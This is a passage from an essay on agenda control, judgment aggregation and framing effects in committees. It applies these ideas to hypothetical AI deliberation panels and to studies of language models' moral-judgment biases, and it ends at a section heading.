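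Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. Voters approved the first proposal in 69 of them, the second in 25, the third in 13 and the fourth in 4. The estimates supported the model. Earlier work on Oregon had found the threat particularly strong where the fallback was too small to keep the schools open. In a few districts voters rejected the proposals anyway, and the schools closed for several months.

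The superintendents lacked the perfect information that the simple model assumes. They lost the first vote in 42 districts, and Ladha and colleagues found no sign that they learned from these defeats. Voters were poorly informed too. They seemed to overlook much of the state grant money, which made the fallback look worse than it was and helped the superintendents. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a separate study of Oregon votes between 1981 and 1986, likewise found that large districts used low fallbacks and implied threats of closure to get more money than voters wanted to spend.

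Districts with low fallbacks may have differed from the others in ways that also affected spending, so a change in the fallback itself is better evidence. From 1987 to 1990 Oregon gave districts a "safety net", which let them spend at least as much as in the previous year whatever the voters decided. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) uses data from this period and finds that, as the model predicts, the safety net sharply limited superintendents' ability to use the fallback as a threat. Other things may also have changed in 1987, but together the Oregon studies make a strong case that a bad fallback gives an agenda-setter real power.

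### A flying club and some student committees

The economists Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier discussions had cut the number of possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those. The club planned to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott used their chance to shape the agenda in favor of their own preferences, and the club chose the kind of fleet they wanted.

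Nobody can compare several hundred fleets in pairs in one evening, so a meeting of this kind needs questions that eliminate many at once, such as how many aircraft to have or whether to include a larger model. Members then vote between groups of fleets. One member may choose the group that contains her favourite, while another avoids the group that contains the fleet he dislikes most. Someone who knows roughly what the members want and how they make such choices can arrange the groups so that the strongest rivals to a particular fleet are eliminated early.

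One evening at one club can't show how reliable the method is, since the members might have chosen that fleet anyway. Levine and Plott concluded that control of the agenda alone seemed enough to control the decision in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew how wide those circumstances were or exactly which principles were at work.

Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, tested a simpler kind of control. They had committees of five MBA students each choose a point on a grid. Each student had a different ideal point and could earn credit towards a course grade by getting the committee close to it. The experimenters placed the ideal points so that one location, (39, 68), would beat every other in a majority vote. In seven committees, any member could propose amendments. These committees ended up 2.2 units from that location on average,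 even though discussion started from a motion far away.

In the other committees only one member, the convener, could propose amendments. Eight committees had a convener whose ideal point was about 131 units from the majority's choice, and they moved nearly 50 units on average, mostly in the convener's direction. Five had a convener whose ideal point was about 47 units away, and they moved about 10. Exclusive control over amendments mattered, but less than the take-it-or-leave-it model predicts. A committee that failed to agree got the point (−200, −200), which was far worse for everyone than the convener's ideal, so a convener could have insisted on that ideal. No committee chose it, and one of the eight chose (39, 68) exactly. The members could talk to one another, and perhaps the conveners found it hard to demand everything from people sitting across the table.

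### Members who look ahead

McKelvey's planner relies on members who don't think ahead. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara do think ahead, and they will vote on A against B, then on the winner against C. Ann sees that if A wins the first vote, it will lose to C, her least favourite. She therefore votes for B, which can beat C, and B wins. Foresight has changed the winner, but the result still depends on the order of the votes. By the same reasoning, C wins if the first vote is between B and C, and A wins if it is between A and C.

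Looking ahead protects members more from an agenda setter when there are more options. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier result by Shepsle and Barry Weingast about a setter who announces a fixed list of proposals before voting begins, to members who look ahead. She can't reach a policy that would lose a majority vote to the starting policy and to every policy that beats the starting policy. This often rules out the policy she wants most. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that this literature considers only one type of agenda, and that the other types common in legislatures give the setter more influence, even over members who vote strategically.

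Ali and colleagues drop the fixed list. Their setter makes one proposal at a time and can adapt it to what has happened so far. The winner of each vote becomes the current policy, and the group carries out whichever policy wins the last round. Everyone anticipates later rounds, and the setter can't commit to a plan in advance.

In their example the policies are *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. The setter likes them in that order, and the current policy is *z*, her least favourite. One possible set of voters ranks them as follows:

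- Voter 1: *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*
- Voter 2: *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*
- Voter 3: *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*

All three voters prefer *z* to *w*, yet the setter gets *w* in three rounds. Working backwards from the last round explains why. In that round, she proposes her favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one. Depending on which policy is current, this replaces *z* with *y*, *y* with *x*, or *x* with *w*.

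Now suppose two rounds remain and the current policy is *z*. She proposes *y*. The voters know that accepting will lead to *x* and rejecting will lead to *y*, and since a majority prefers *x* to *y*, they accept. If the current policy is *y* with two rounds left, she proposes *x*, and by similar reasoning, the final policy is *w*.

In the first of the three rounds, accepting *y* leads to *w* and rejecting it leads to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so *y* passes, and *x* and *w* follow. All the voters would be better off rejecting every proposal and keeping *z*. But in the last round voters 2 and 3 would prefer *y* to *z*, so a plan to reject everything would fail.

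Ali and colleagues prove that an agenda-setter with enough rounds of proposals gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium, whatever the starting policy, if for every other policy there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Without this condition, she can't always get her favourite. The condition almost always holds when policies vary along three or more dimensions, so she may gain by tying a simple question to unrelated ones. It also holds for any problem if she can add payments to her proposals, and three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule.

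The result depends on a deadline. In other models that Ali and colleagues discuss, the group can reconsider its decision indefinitely, and the setter has much less power. She therefore has a reason to invent a deadline if none exists. The result also assumes that only she can make proposals throughout. Ali and colleagues cite studies finding that congressional committee chairs have disproportionate influence. This fits the model, although chairs also have other sources of influence.

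### How common are cycles?

In the 1980s the political scientist William Riker argued from results like McKelvey's that if the agenda can decide the outcome, a vote can't reliably show what the people want. Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that cycles are rare in practice. He re-examined the historical episodes that Riker had offered as cycles and argued that they were not cycles at all. Ingham (2013) maintains that Mackie greatly overstates the case against Riker, and finds neither good theoretical reasons nor solid evidence to hope that deliberation gets rid of cycles.

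If three people ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in eighteen, would produce a cycle. Real opinions are less random. When people broadly agree on how policies line up from left to right, and each prefers policies closer to their own position, cycles disappear. This supports Mackie on ordinary legislation that divides people along a single line. It doesn't support him when people are dividing a fixed sum of money, because any division can lose to another that gives a majority a little more at somebody else's expense.

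The shortage of recorded cycles is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a chair exploits the cycle among Ann, Ben and Cara, the minutes will contain two votes and no cycle. Historians then have to reconstruct the third comparison from speeches and letters, and they tend to disagree about how to do so. Even if Mackie is right about cycles, his argument doesn't refute Romer and Rosenthal's, because an official with the only proposal can exploit voters whose preferences contain no cycle.

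### Trading votes

Members can also cooperate by supporting one another's favourite proposals. In one experiment, this made them more vulnerable to a chair who controls the order of business, although it could also protect them. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2020) describes the experiment, in which committees of three voted on three proposals in turn. Each proposal that passed gave a different member six points and took two points from each of the others, so everyone gained two points if all three passed. Members could not make binding promises, so purely selfish members would vote down every proposal and the order would make no difference.

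The participants often helped each other anyway. Proposals early in the sequence did better, because a member who supported one could hope for a favour in return when her own came up. When a chair chose the sequence, she could gain by putting her own proposal early, particularly if members could see each other's votes. Members who did badly from the chosen order were less likely to support the chair's proposal, but the effect was too small to deter her. Chairs also returned favours more often than other members, so their power wasn't purely at the others' expense.

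### Panels that argue instead of voting

A panel of AI systems may never take a vote. If it has one consistent ranking of the options, the order in which it compares them doesn't affect its choice, because the highest-ranked option on the list wins every comparison whenever it comes up.

But a single reasoner can also have circular preferences. Suppose a system judges options by cost, safety and fairness, and prefers whichever of two options does better on at least two of the three. If the ranking by cost matches Ann's, the ranking by safety matches Ben's and the ranking by fairness matches Cara's, the system will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If it compares options in pairs and permanently drops each loser, a natural way to handle a long list, the last option to enter will win again. Adding up scores on the three criteria, as with the job candidates John and Mary, would prevent this.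 Repeating the comparisons in a different order would reveal the problem.

Romer and Rosenthal's result carries over almost unchanged. A system that thinks the right budget is 50 will correctly say yes if asked whether 99 is better than nothing. Ali and colleagues' result carries over less well, because their setter exploits disagreement among the voters. She could do the same to a panel of models with conflicting values, but not to a panel that shares one consistent ranking, because it would accept only changes it considers improvements.

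A consistent ranking doesn't protect a panel against a missing option. If a panel would rank four options D, A, B, C, but its brief lists only A, B and C, it will choose A whatever order they are considered in. In a panel that argues, any member who thinks of D can propose it if the brief allows additions. The same freedom kept Kormendi and Plott's open committees close to the majority's choice.

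### A shortlist of dates

The star-settlement panel worked from a shortlist that contained only dates. Suppose the choices were to settle other systems within 25, 50, 100 or 200 years. Dates lie along a single line, so the panel's preferences are unlikely to form a cycle. The inspectors could repeat the comparisons in all 24 orders, get 50 years each time, and correctly conclude that nobody had manipulated the order.

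But the panel might have preferred to send only uncrewed probes for the next century and then decide about settlers. If so, fifty years was only the best of the options listed. A legal duty to consider doing nothing would have added "never" to the list, but not the option of sending probes first.

The assembly would have even less choice if it could only accept or reject the panel's date. Suppose the median delegate thinks 200 years is about right, and rejecting the proposal would leave in force a treaty that bans settlement for 350 years. If delegates dislike settling too early as much as settling too late by the same number of years, the earliest date that can pass is 50 years, because 50 and 350 are equally far from 200. If the treaty's ban lasted only 250 years, nothing earlier than 150 years would pass.

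## Splitting the question and fixing the premises

An agenda-setter who expects to lose a vote on a conclusion can sometimes win by having the group vote instead on two or three premises that together imply it. A majority can accept each premise even when most members reject the conclusion.

### The central bank's inflation forecast

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose three-member board settles disagreements by majority vote. The chair knows that most members think prices won't rise, but he wants the board to conclude that they will, perhaps so that it will raise interest rates. He takes "prices will rise" off the agenda and replaces it with two other propositions.

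| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise | Yes | No | No | No |
| GDP will grow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If GDP grows, prices will rise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Members 1 and 3 vote for growth, and Members 1 and 2 vote for the link between growth and prices. The two results entail that prices will rise, which only Member 1 believes. Nobody has lied or changed their mind. The minutes include both correctly counted votes and the valid inference, but they omit the first row of the table.

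This can happen even when the chair isn't trying to manipulate the result. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, describes a well-known case from legal theory. Three judges must find for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds only that there was a contract, another finds only that there was a breach, and the third finds both. If the court votes separately on the contract and the breach, each gets two votes and the plaintiff wins. If it votes directly on the verdict, the defendant wins two to one. Much of the legal literature on such cases is about when a court should use each method.

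Voting on reasons has merit because a board that has voted on growth and on the link can explain its forecast. The problem in the central bank is that the chair chose the method after learning what result each would produce.

### Would a better voting rule help?

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine several people's yes-or-no answers to connected questions into one consistent set. Dietrich uses it to ask whether any voting rule would have stopped the chair.

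His answer relies on three ideas. The first is the *scope* of an agenda, which is everything a group settles whenever it answers all the agenda's questions consistently. A group that decides whether it is sunny and whether it is warm has also settled whether it is both, even if nobody votes on that.

*Independence* means that the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question. Without it, an agenda-setter can reverse the group's answer to one question by adding or removing other questions.

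*Implicit consensus preservation* means that if every member's answers imply some proposition in the scope, the group's answers must imply it too. This is equivalent to requiring the group to adopt one member's full set of answers, though it can be a different member each time. Some familiar rules fail this test. The Borda count, which awards points according to each member's ranking, can put an option first even when every member ranks it second.

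Dietrich proves that on every agenda except tiny and nested ones, only dictatorial rules satisfy both conditions. A dictatorial rule always adopts the same member's answers, whatever the others think. The theorem assumes that the group has at least three members, that members may hold any consistent opinions, and that the rule always gives complete and consistent answers.

A tiny agenda has at most two questions. In a nested agenda, the propositions form a chain in which each implies the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 2%", "by at most 3%" and "by at most 4%". Each member has a cut-off point, and majority voting gives the same answers as the member whose cut-off is in the middle. The three propositions in the central bank's table can't be put in this form, but the star-settlement panel's shortlist of dates can, because anyone who thinks the best date is within 50 years must also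 think it is within 100.

The chair's agenda is tiny, and majority voting on it satisfies both conditions. He gets his way by switching agendas, so a rule that stopped him would have to give matching results across agendas. The table shows what the group would have to give up for several kinds of protection, assuming it adopts its members' views whenever they agree about everything.

| What a change of agenda must not reverse | What the voting rule must be like |
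|---|---|
| Answers to questions that appear on both agendas | Dictatorial on some agendas, such as rankings of three or more options |
| Anything that both agendas settle, even by implication | Dictatorial on every agenda with more than one question |
| Anything that both agendas settle and every member accepts | Not necessarily dictatorial |
| Answers to questions on both agendas, and anything that both settle and every member accepts | Dictatorial on every agenda that is neither tiny nor nested |

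Only the protection in the second row would stop the chair, and no group would want it given its consequences. Protecting answers to listed questions would fail because "prices will rise" isn't on his new agenda, and protecting unanimous conclusions would fail because Member 1 disagrees with the others. So a better voting rule can limit the kinds of reversal that are possible, but it can't remove agenda-sensitivity in general.

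### Which condition to give up

Many theorists would give up independence. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) accepts that the impossibility results count against independence, since consistency is the more natural demand. But it also gives reasons to keep independence, including that the resulting rules are easier to calculate and to justify to the public.

Suppose the board gives up independence, votes on all three propositions and adopts the consistent set of answers that matches the most individual votes. Each member's own set matches five of the nine votes, and the only other consistent set matches four. Three sets therefore tie, and the forecast depends on how the board breaks the tie. The same rule produces a forecast that prices won't rise if only the first proposition is on the agenda, but its answers imply that prices will rise if only the other two are. Computer scientists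 call this method the Kemeny rule, and *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) treats adding and deleting issues as ways to control its outcome.

A group could also keep a weaker form of independence. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, propose that only logically connected questions should affect one another. In their example, people label one photograph that may show Paris and another that may show Rome, and their answers about the first should not affect the result for the second. Several known rules, including Kemeny's, satisfy this requirement. The requirement stops an agenda-setter from using unrelated questions to change an answer, but it wouldn't help the board, because growth and inflation are connected.

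Giving up implicit consensus preservation works better in the contract case. Under a unanimity rule, the court accepts the contract, the breach or the verdict only if all three judges do. The judges unanimously accept the verdict exactly when they unanimously accept both reasons, so nobody can gain by splitting the question. The drawback is that the court in the example denies both the contract and the breach, although every judge accepts at least one of them. The rule also strongly favours defendants, which may be acceptable in a trial.

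The same rule fails at the central bank. The board members don't unanimously agree that GDP will grow, or that prices will rise if it does, so the board would have to deny both claims. But denying the second claim means saying that GDP will grow without prices rising, which contradicts the denial of the first.

Another approach is to change when members state their views. *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and the Worth of Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation* (Vannucci, 2022) studies rankings of options instead of yes-or-no judgments. If members submit their rankings of all admissible options together with their proposals for the agenda, many rules that treat members equally resist agenda manipulation, though they sometimes end in stalemate, for instance when the rankings form a majority cycle. If members settle the agenda first and rank the options afterwards, a rule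 must again satisfy independence to resist manipulation. Collecting rankings and proposals together would be a sensible precaution for a panel, but the panel would still need another procedure to decide which options are admissible.

### Early decisions that bind later ones

An agenda-setter can also leave every question on the agenda and choose which to settle first. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) gives the example of a government whose three members all agree that it can spend more on two of its three services without raising taxes, but not on all three.

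| | More for education | More for health | More for defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the government votes on taxes in January, it rules out an increase. It then approves more money for education in February and for health in March, so in April it has to refuse more money for defence, although a majority favours it. If it starts with the three services instead, it approves them all and then has to raise taxes, which every member opposes. In that case the minutes need not contain a vote on taxes, because the spending decisions have settled the matter.

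List calls this path-dependence. He assumes that earlier decisions bind later ones, as when a court follows precedent or a government would lose credibility by going back on its word. He proves that considering the propositions in different orders can lead to contradictory answers if and only if the decision-maker's initial views on the separate propositions can't all be true together. The majority's views in the government are inconsistent in this way, even though each member's views are consistent. No method can avoid such inconsistency for all the opinions that members might hold if it treats members equally, decides each proposition from the votes on it alone and always answers every question.

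Members can also exploit path-dependence. If the group votes on taxes first and Member 3 cares most about defence, she can vote against more money for health even though she supports it. The health proposal then fails, and the government can afford defence.

Requiring a large enough supermajority prevents contradictory outcomes. With five propositions (the four in the table and the agreed link between them), each needs the support of more than four-fifths of the members under List's theorem, which in a group of three means everyone. But this rule leaves many questions unanswered. Majority voting also avoids contradictions if the members can line up from left to right so that, on every proposition, all the supporters stand on one side of all the opponents. The group's judgments then match those of the member in the middle.

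Another precaution is to have an outsider fix the order of the issues. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) describes such a procedure, by Peleg and Zamir, in which the group takes the issues in a set order and votes only on those that earlier answers have left open. This prevents a chair from choosing the order after hearing what everyone thinks. The outcome still depends on the order, so the choice of outsider matters.

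A single person can be path-dependent as well. In List's example, someone is inclined to accept four claims:

- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If they should, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- National service reduces youth crime.
- If it does, national service is justifiable.

If he starts with the first two claims, he concludes that national service is unjustifiable. He later accepts the evidence about crime but has to deny that it justifies the policy. If he starts with the last two, he concludes that national service is justifiable and later has to deny that young people should be free to decide their own plans. Both arguments are valid and start from claims he found plausible, but their conclusions contradict each other.

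### What a conclusion takes for granted

A valid argument from a premise P to a conclusion C establishes "if P, then C". Establishing C also requires showing that P is true. A deliberation whose brief fixes P in advance has not shown this, however good its reasoning, so a careful report of the result would keep the "if". Summaries often state only C, because the people who asked for advice want to know what to do.

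Ignoring uncertainty about the premises can make a conclusion look much safer than it is. If a conclusion rests on five independent premises, each 90% likely to be true, the chance all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If one is false, the conclusion might still be true, but the argument would no longer support it.

No deliberation can prove everything it relies on, so fixing some premises is reasonable. A panel on carbon taxes would never finish if it first had to establish the laws of thermodynamics. Fixing a premise is dangerous when the premise is open to doubt and affects the answer.

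A premise set by the brief can escape challenge even when it is stated on the first page. Each step that uses the premise cites the brief accurately and follows from what it cites, so an inspector who samples that step will correctly mark it as sound. No step addresses whether the premise is true, so the record contains no wrong answer to that question for the inspector to find. The inspector may also take the premise for part of the assignment, which the panel had no authority to question.

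A fixed premise has the same effect as the first decision in List's sequences. The man who started with young people's freedom ended up denying that a fall in crime could justify national service. He had found no fault with that claim, but it came up after he had accepted others that ruled it out. Likewise, a panel that finds evidence against a fixed premise has to explain the evidence away. The record will then contain criticism of the evidence but not of the premise.

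Some logic textbooks have students write beside each line of a proof the numbers of the assumptions it depends on. A deliberation record could include similar notes, so that an inspector could quickly see which conclusions depend on a given premise and whether the summary mentions it. This would take little effort, though someone would still need outside knowledge to judge whether the premise is true.

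### Where moral reflection starts

If the doubtful premise is factual, people can at least look for evidence. Moral premises are harder, because people may disagree about what counts as evidence for them.

Philosophers often describe moral reasoning as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that one first has to ask which judgments to let in. A permissive view lets in any opinion. John Rawls, who gave the method its name, let in only considered judgments, which people make calmly and without a personal stake in the answer. Someone therefore has to choose which judgments to admit before reflection begins, much as someone writing a brief chooses what to include, and that choice may affect the conclusion.

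In the national-service example, two people could share the same four inclinations, start from different ends of the list, and finish with opposite views that are each consistent. List's theorem implies that this can't happen to someone whose initial views are all consistent with one another, but such a person would have much less need for moral reflection.

One reply is that good reflection doesn't treat early conclusions as binding. The man could go back, consider the four claims together and give up whichever seems least plausible. This is a good reply to the problem of order, and a reason not to let a panel's early findings bind its later ones. But the result would still depend on how plausible each claim seemed to him at the start, which probably varies with upbringing.

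Those who expect convergence reply that if moral questions have correct answers and careful thought tends to find them, people who start in different places should end up closer together, as scientists with rival theories often do as evidence accumulates. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree, and compared their supporters to climbers on different sides of the same mountain. On this view, where people start affects how long their reflection takes more than what they conclude.

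Computer models give this hope only partial support. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated a formal version of the method and found that it increased agreement but did not lead to a unique endpoint. He concludes that the method can justify more than one position, but not every position. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every individual reaches an equilibrium, and found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

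Neither model can show whether moral truths exist, and both may leave out ways that real people learn from experience. Still, the results make it risky to assume that long enough deliberation will correct a badly chosen starting point. If reflection narrows disagreement without ending it, whoever writes the starting premises may be choosing among the remaining endpoints.

There may be no neutral set of premises to use instead. A brief that fixes none leaves an AI panel to start from whatever moral views it picked up in training. A brief limited to premises everyone accepts would be fairer but may be too weak to settle much, just as requiring unanimity would have left List's government without a spending plan.

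### Two assumptions about waiting

In its brief, the secretariat told the star-settlement panel to assume that delay causes some loss and that waiting yields no knowledge. Under those premises, the earliest feasible date is best. If engineers expect the first ships to be ready in forty years, the best date on the shortlist of 25, 50, 100 and 200 years is 50, which the panel could have worked out in an afternoon. Its two million steps may contain excellent estimates of the loss from delay, but any estimate above zero gives the same answer.

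The second assumption matters more than it seems to. Suppose that waiting from year 50 to year 100 would lose 1% of the value of settlement, but would have a 10% chance of revealing a correctable mistake in the plan that would otherwise destroy 30% of that value. The chance to learn is worth 10% of 30%, or 3%, so waiting is better by two percentage points. The brief sets that 3% to zero, which makes going early better by one point.

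The assumption that waiting yields no knowledge is also hard to believe. Astronomers confirmed the first planets outside the Solar System only in the 1990s and have since found thousands, so fifty years of waiting would very likely teach people something about where to go. They might also learn whether they should go, which is the point of a long reflection. By assuming otherwise, the brief rules out the case for such a reflection before the panel can consider it.

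The panel's members presumably know about the planets. If one mentions the discoveries, the others can cite the brief and reply that such findings are outside the assignment. In the record, this will look like a digression that the panel was right to cut short.

The panel has established that if delay does harm and people learn nothing by waiting, fifty years is the best of the four dates. In the assembly's summary, that premise is missing, and the conclusion is simply that humanity should settle other systems within fifty years. An inspector can catch this omission from the record alone, by comparing the summary with the brief. To find out how much it matters, somebody would have to doubt the premise enough to change it and run the panel again.

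Letting the panel vote on the two assumptions would be better than dictating them, but it might not change the result. Suppose the panel has nine members. Three accept both assumptions, three accept only that delay is costly, and three accept only that waiting yields no new information. Each assumption passes six to three, and together they imply the earliest feasible date, even though only three members accept both.

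## How the wording of a question changes the answer

An agenda-setter can change the answer by rewording the question, even if the options and premises stay the same. Psychologists and political scientists call a way of describing a choice a frame, because it makes some features more prominent than others. Experiments since the 1980s show that frames often change people's answers, though usually by less than the most famous example suggests. Language models are also sensitive to wording, in some respects more than people are.

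### Same facts or different facts

An equivalency frame restates the same facts in different words. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and anyone who knows one figure can work out the other. An emphasis frame stresses one true consideration over another. A newspaper can present an extremist group's rally as a test of free speech or as a danger to public safety, and both descriptions may be accurate.

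Only equivalency frames, which describe the same option in different words, plainly lead people to break the rules of consistent choice. A patient who would accept an operation on hearing that 90% survive, but refuse it on hearing that 10% die, would be both accepting and refusing the same operation. This breaks a rule that decision theorists call description invariance, which says that someone who prefers *x* to *y* under one description should prefer *x* to *y* under any other description they would recognise as equivalent. The rule implies that the patient's two choices can't both be right, but it doesn't determine which one is.

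A reader might support a rally after reading an article about free speech but oppose it after reading one about violence. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the articles gave the reader different things to think about. If nobody mentioned the risk of violence and it would have changed the reader's mind, this is close to an omission, except that the reader may have known about the risk all along and not thought of it.

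An inspector can calculate a death rate from a survival rate using the record alone. But if the record is full of arguments about free speech, the inspector can't tell from it that public safety was the missing topic.

Some wordings are hard to classify. In American surveys, far more people say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than say the same about "welfare". The two terms cover much of the same spending, but they bring different programmes and recipients to mind.

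### The disease problem

The best-known equivalency frame comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. One group read the choice described in terms of lives saved, and another read it in terms of deaths.

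| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that all 600 will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will |
| Share choosing it | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that all 600 will |
| Share choosing it | 22% | 78% |

If 600 people are at risk, saving 200 means 400 die, so the two rows describe the same options. Each student saw only one version, so no student gave inconsistent answers. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the students (72% minus 22%) would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

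Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to the starting point from which people measure outcomes. The words "will be saved" lead readers to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while "will die" leads them to start from no deaths and count losses. Each additional life adds a little less to how large the gain or loss feels. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* lives feel like √*n*. Saving 200 for certain then feels like √200 ≈ 14.1, and the gamble feels like a third of √600, or about 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. Counted as losses, 400 certain deaths feel like −20, while the gamble feels like two-thirds of −√600, or about −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

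In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues replicated the result in 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants, but the effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, a little over half the original estimate.

The effect is less certain to demonstrate irrationality. "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, Mandel (2014) found that most people took the number to mean "at least 200". On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, where at least 400 die. When he made it clear that the numbers were exact, the effect vanished. But in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) still found the effect after removing the ambiguity.

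This dispute matters less to someone relying on the answer than it does to psychologists. Even if the students interpreted an incomplete sentence reasonably, its wording still determined which programme they recommended.

### When people hear both sides

Emphasis frames can have large effects. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked Americans whether to allow a hate group to hold a rally. When the question began with the importance of free speech, 85% said yes, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence.

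Such striking cases are probably not typical. In *Real, but Limited* (2022), Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behavior. By convention, a medium effect is about half a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of a population to about the 69th percentile. Effects were also small in more realistic experiments, including those in which people heard competing frames.

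Sniderman and Theriault argued that most earlier experiments were unrealistic because they presented only one frame, while in politics people usually hear from both sides. When they gave people both frames together, people tended to take the side that fitted their general political values. This is a good result for open debate, because hearing the opposing case helped people apply the values they already held.

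Competition between arguments doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested arguments about a proposal to limit urban growth. They first measured which arguments people found strong, such as preserving open space on the side in favour and higher housing costs on the side against. Two strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out, but a strong argument beat a weak one even when people heard the weak one more often.

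"Strong" here means persuasive to the audience, and people can find a bad argument persuasive. An agenda-setter who includes both sides can therefore still bias the outcome by choosing a weak version of one side's argument.

### Why discussion may not help

Talking a question over may help people notice how its wording influences their answers, but this depends on whether they all read the same wording.

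In *Political Preference Formation*, Druckman (2004) gave people the disease problem and similar problems in which two wordings describe the same choice. Some answered alone, some also saw the opposite wording, and others discussed the problem in small groups. The framing effect largely disappeared when people saw both wordings or talked with people who had read the other one. Discussion among people who had all read the same version reduced the effect less reliably.

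An earlier experiment by Druckman and Nelson, *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), gave a clearer result for emphasis frames. Participants read articles about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The framing effect disappeared after discussion among people who had read different articles, but persisted when everyone in the discussion had read the same one.

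People in a discussion can only raise points that have occurred to them. If everyone has read that 200 people will be saved, the most likely argument is that a certain rescue is better than a gamble, and each person who makes it confirms what the others already think. Groups whose members lean the same way at the start often lean further by the end, partly because they hear many new arguments for their side and few against it.

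Voting can also amplify a moderate lean. Suppose a committee has nine members who each vote like a randomly chosen student from the disease experiment. If they read about lives saved, a majority will choose the certain programme about 92% of the time. If they read about deaths, a majority will choose it about 3% of the time. The choice would be even more predictable with a larger committee.

One alert member can correct an equivalency frame for the group by pointing out that 400 people will die, since the subtraction is easy. Emphasis frames are harder to correct because someone has to think of a missing consideration, which arithmetic can't supply. In either case, the easiest precaution is to give members different wordings before they talk.

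### Language models that answer no to both questions

Tests of language models' moral judgments have found that changes to a question that don't affect its substance can reverse the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models responded differently when the labels on two options changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral views could not be upheld.

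Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) make the most thorough comparison of models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Their first study compared the models' answers with those of 285 Americans on 22 problems. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine were conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

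The models showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did. They also tended to answer "no" regardless of how a question was worded. For example, someone might ask whether to leave an important call to help a roommate in trouble, and then ask whether to stay on the call instead of helping. Answering "no" to both advises the person first to stay and then to leave.

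Cheung and colleagues found the bias towards "no" in a second study, which included 474 people for comparison. A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, reversing the question changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

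The cause may be the training that companies add to make a model a good assistant. Dolan reports that a version of Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version without that training did not, and neither did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that a panel of different models could share a bias if their developers trained them in similar ways.

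### Does the bias persist in newer models?

All four of those models are now old. Two studies from 2026 test other models and find that wording still matters, though how much varies greatly by model.

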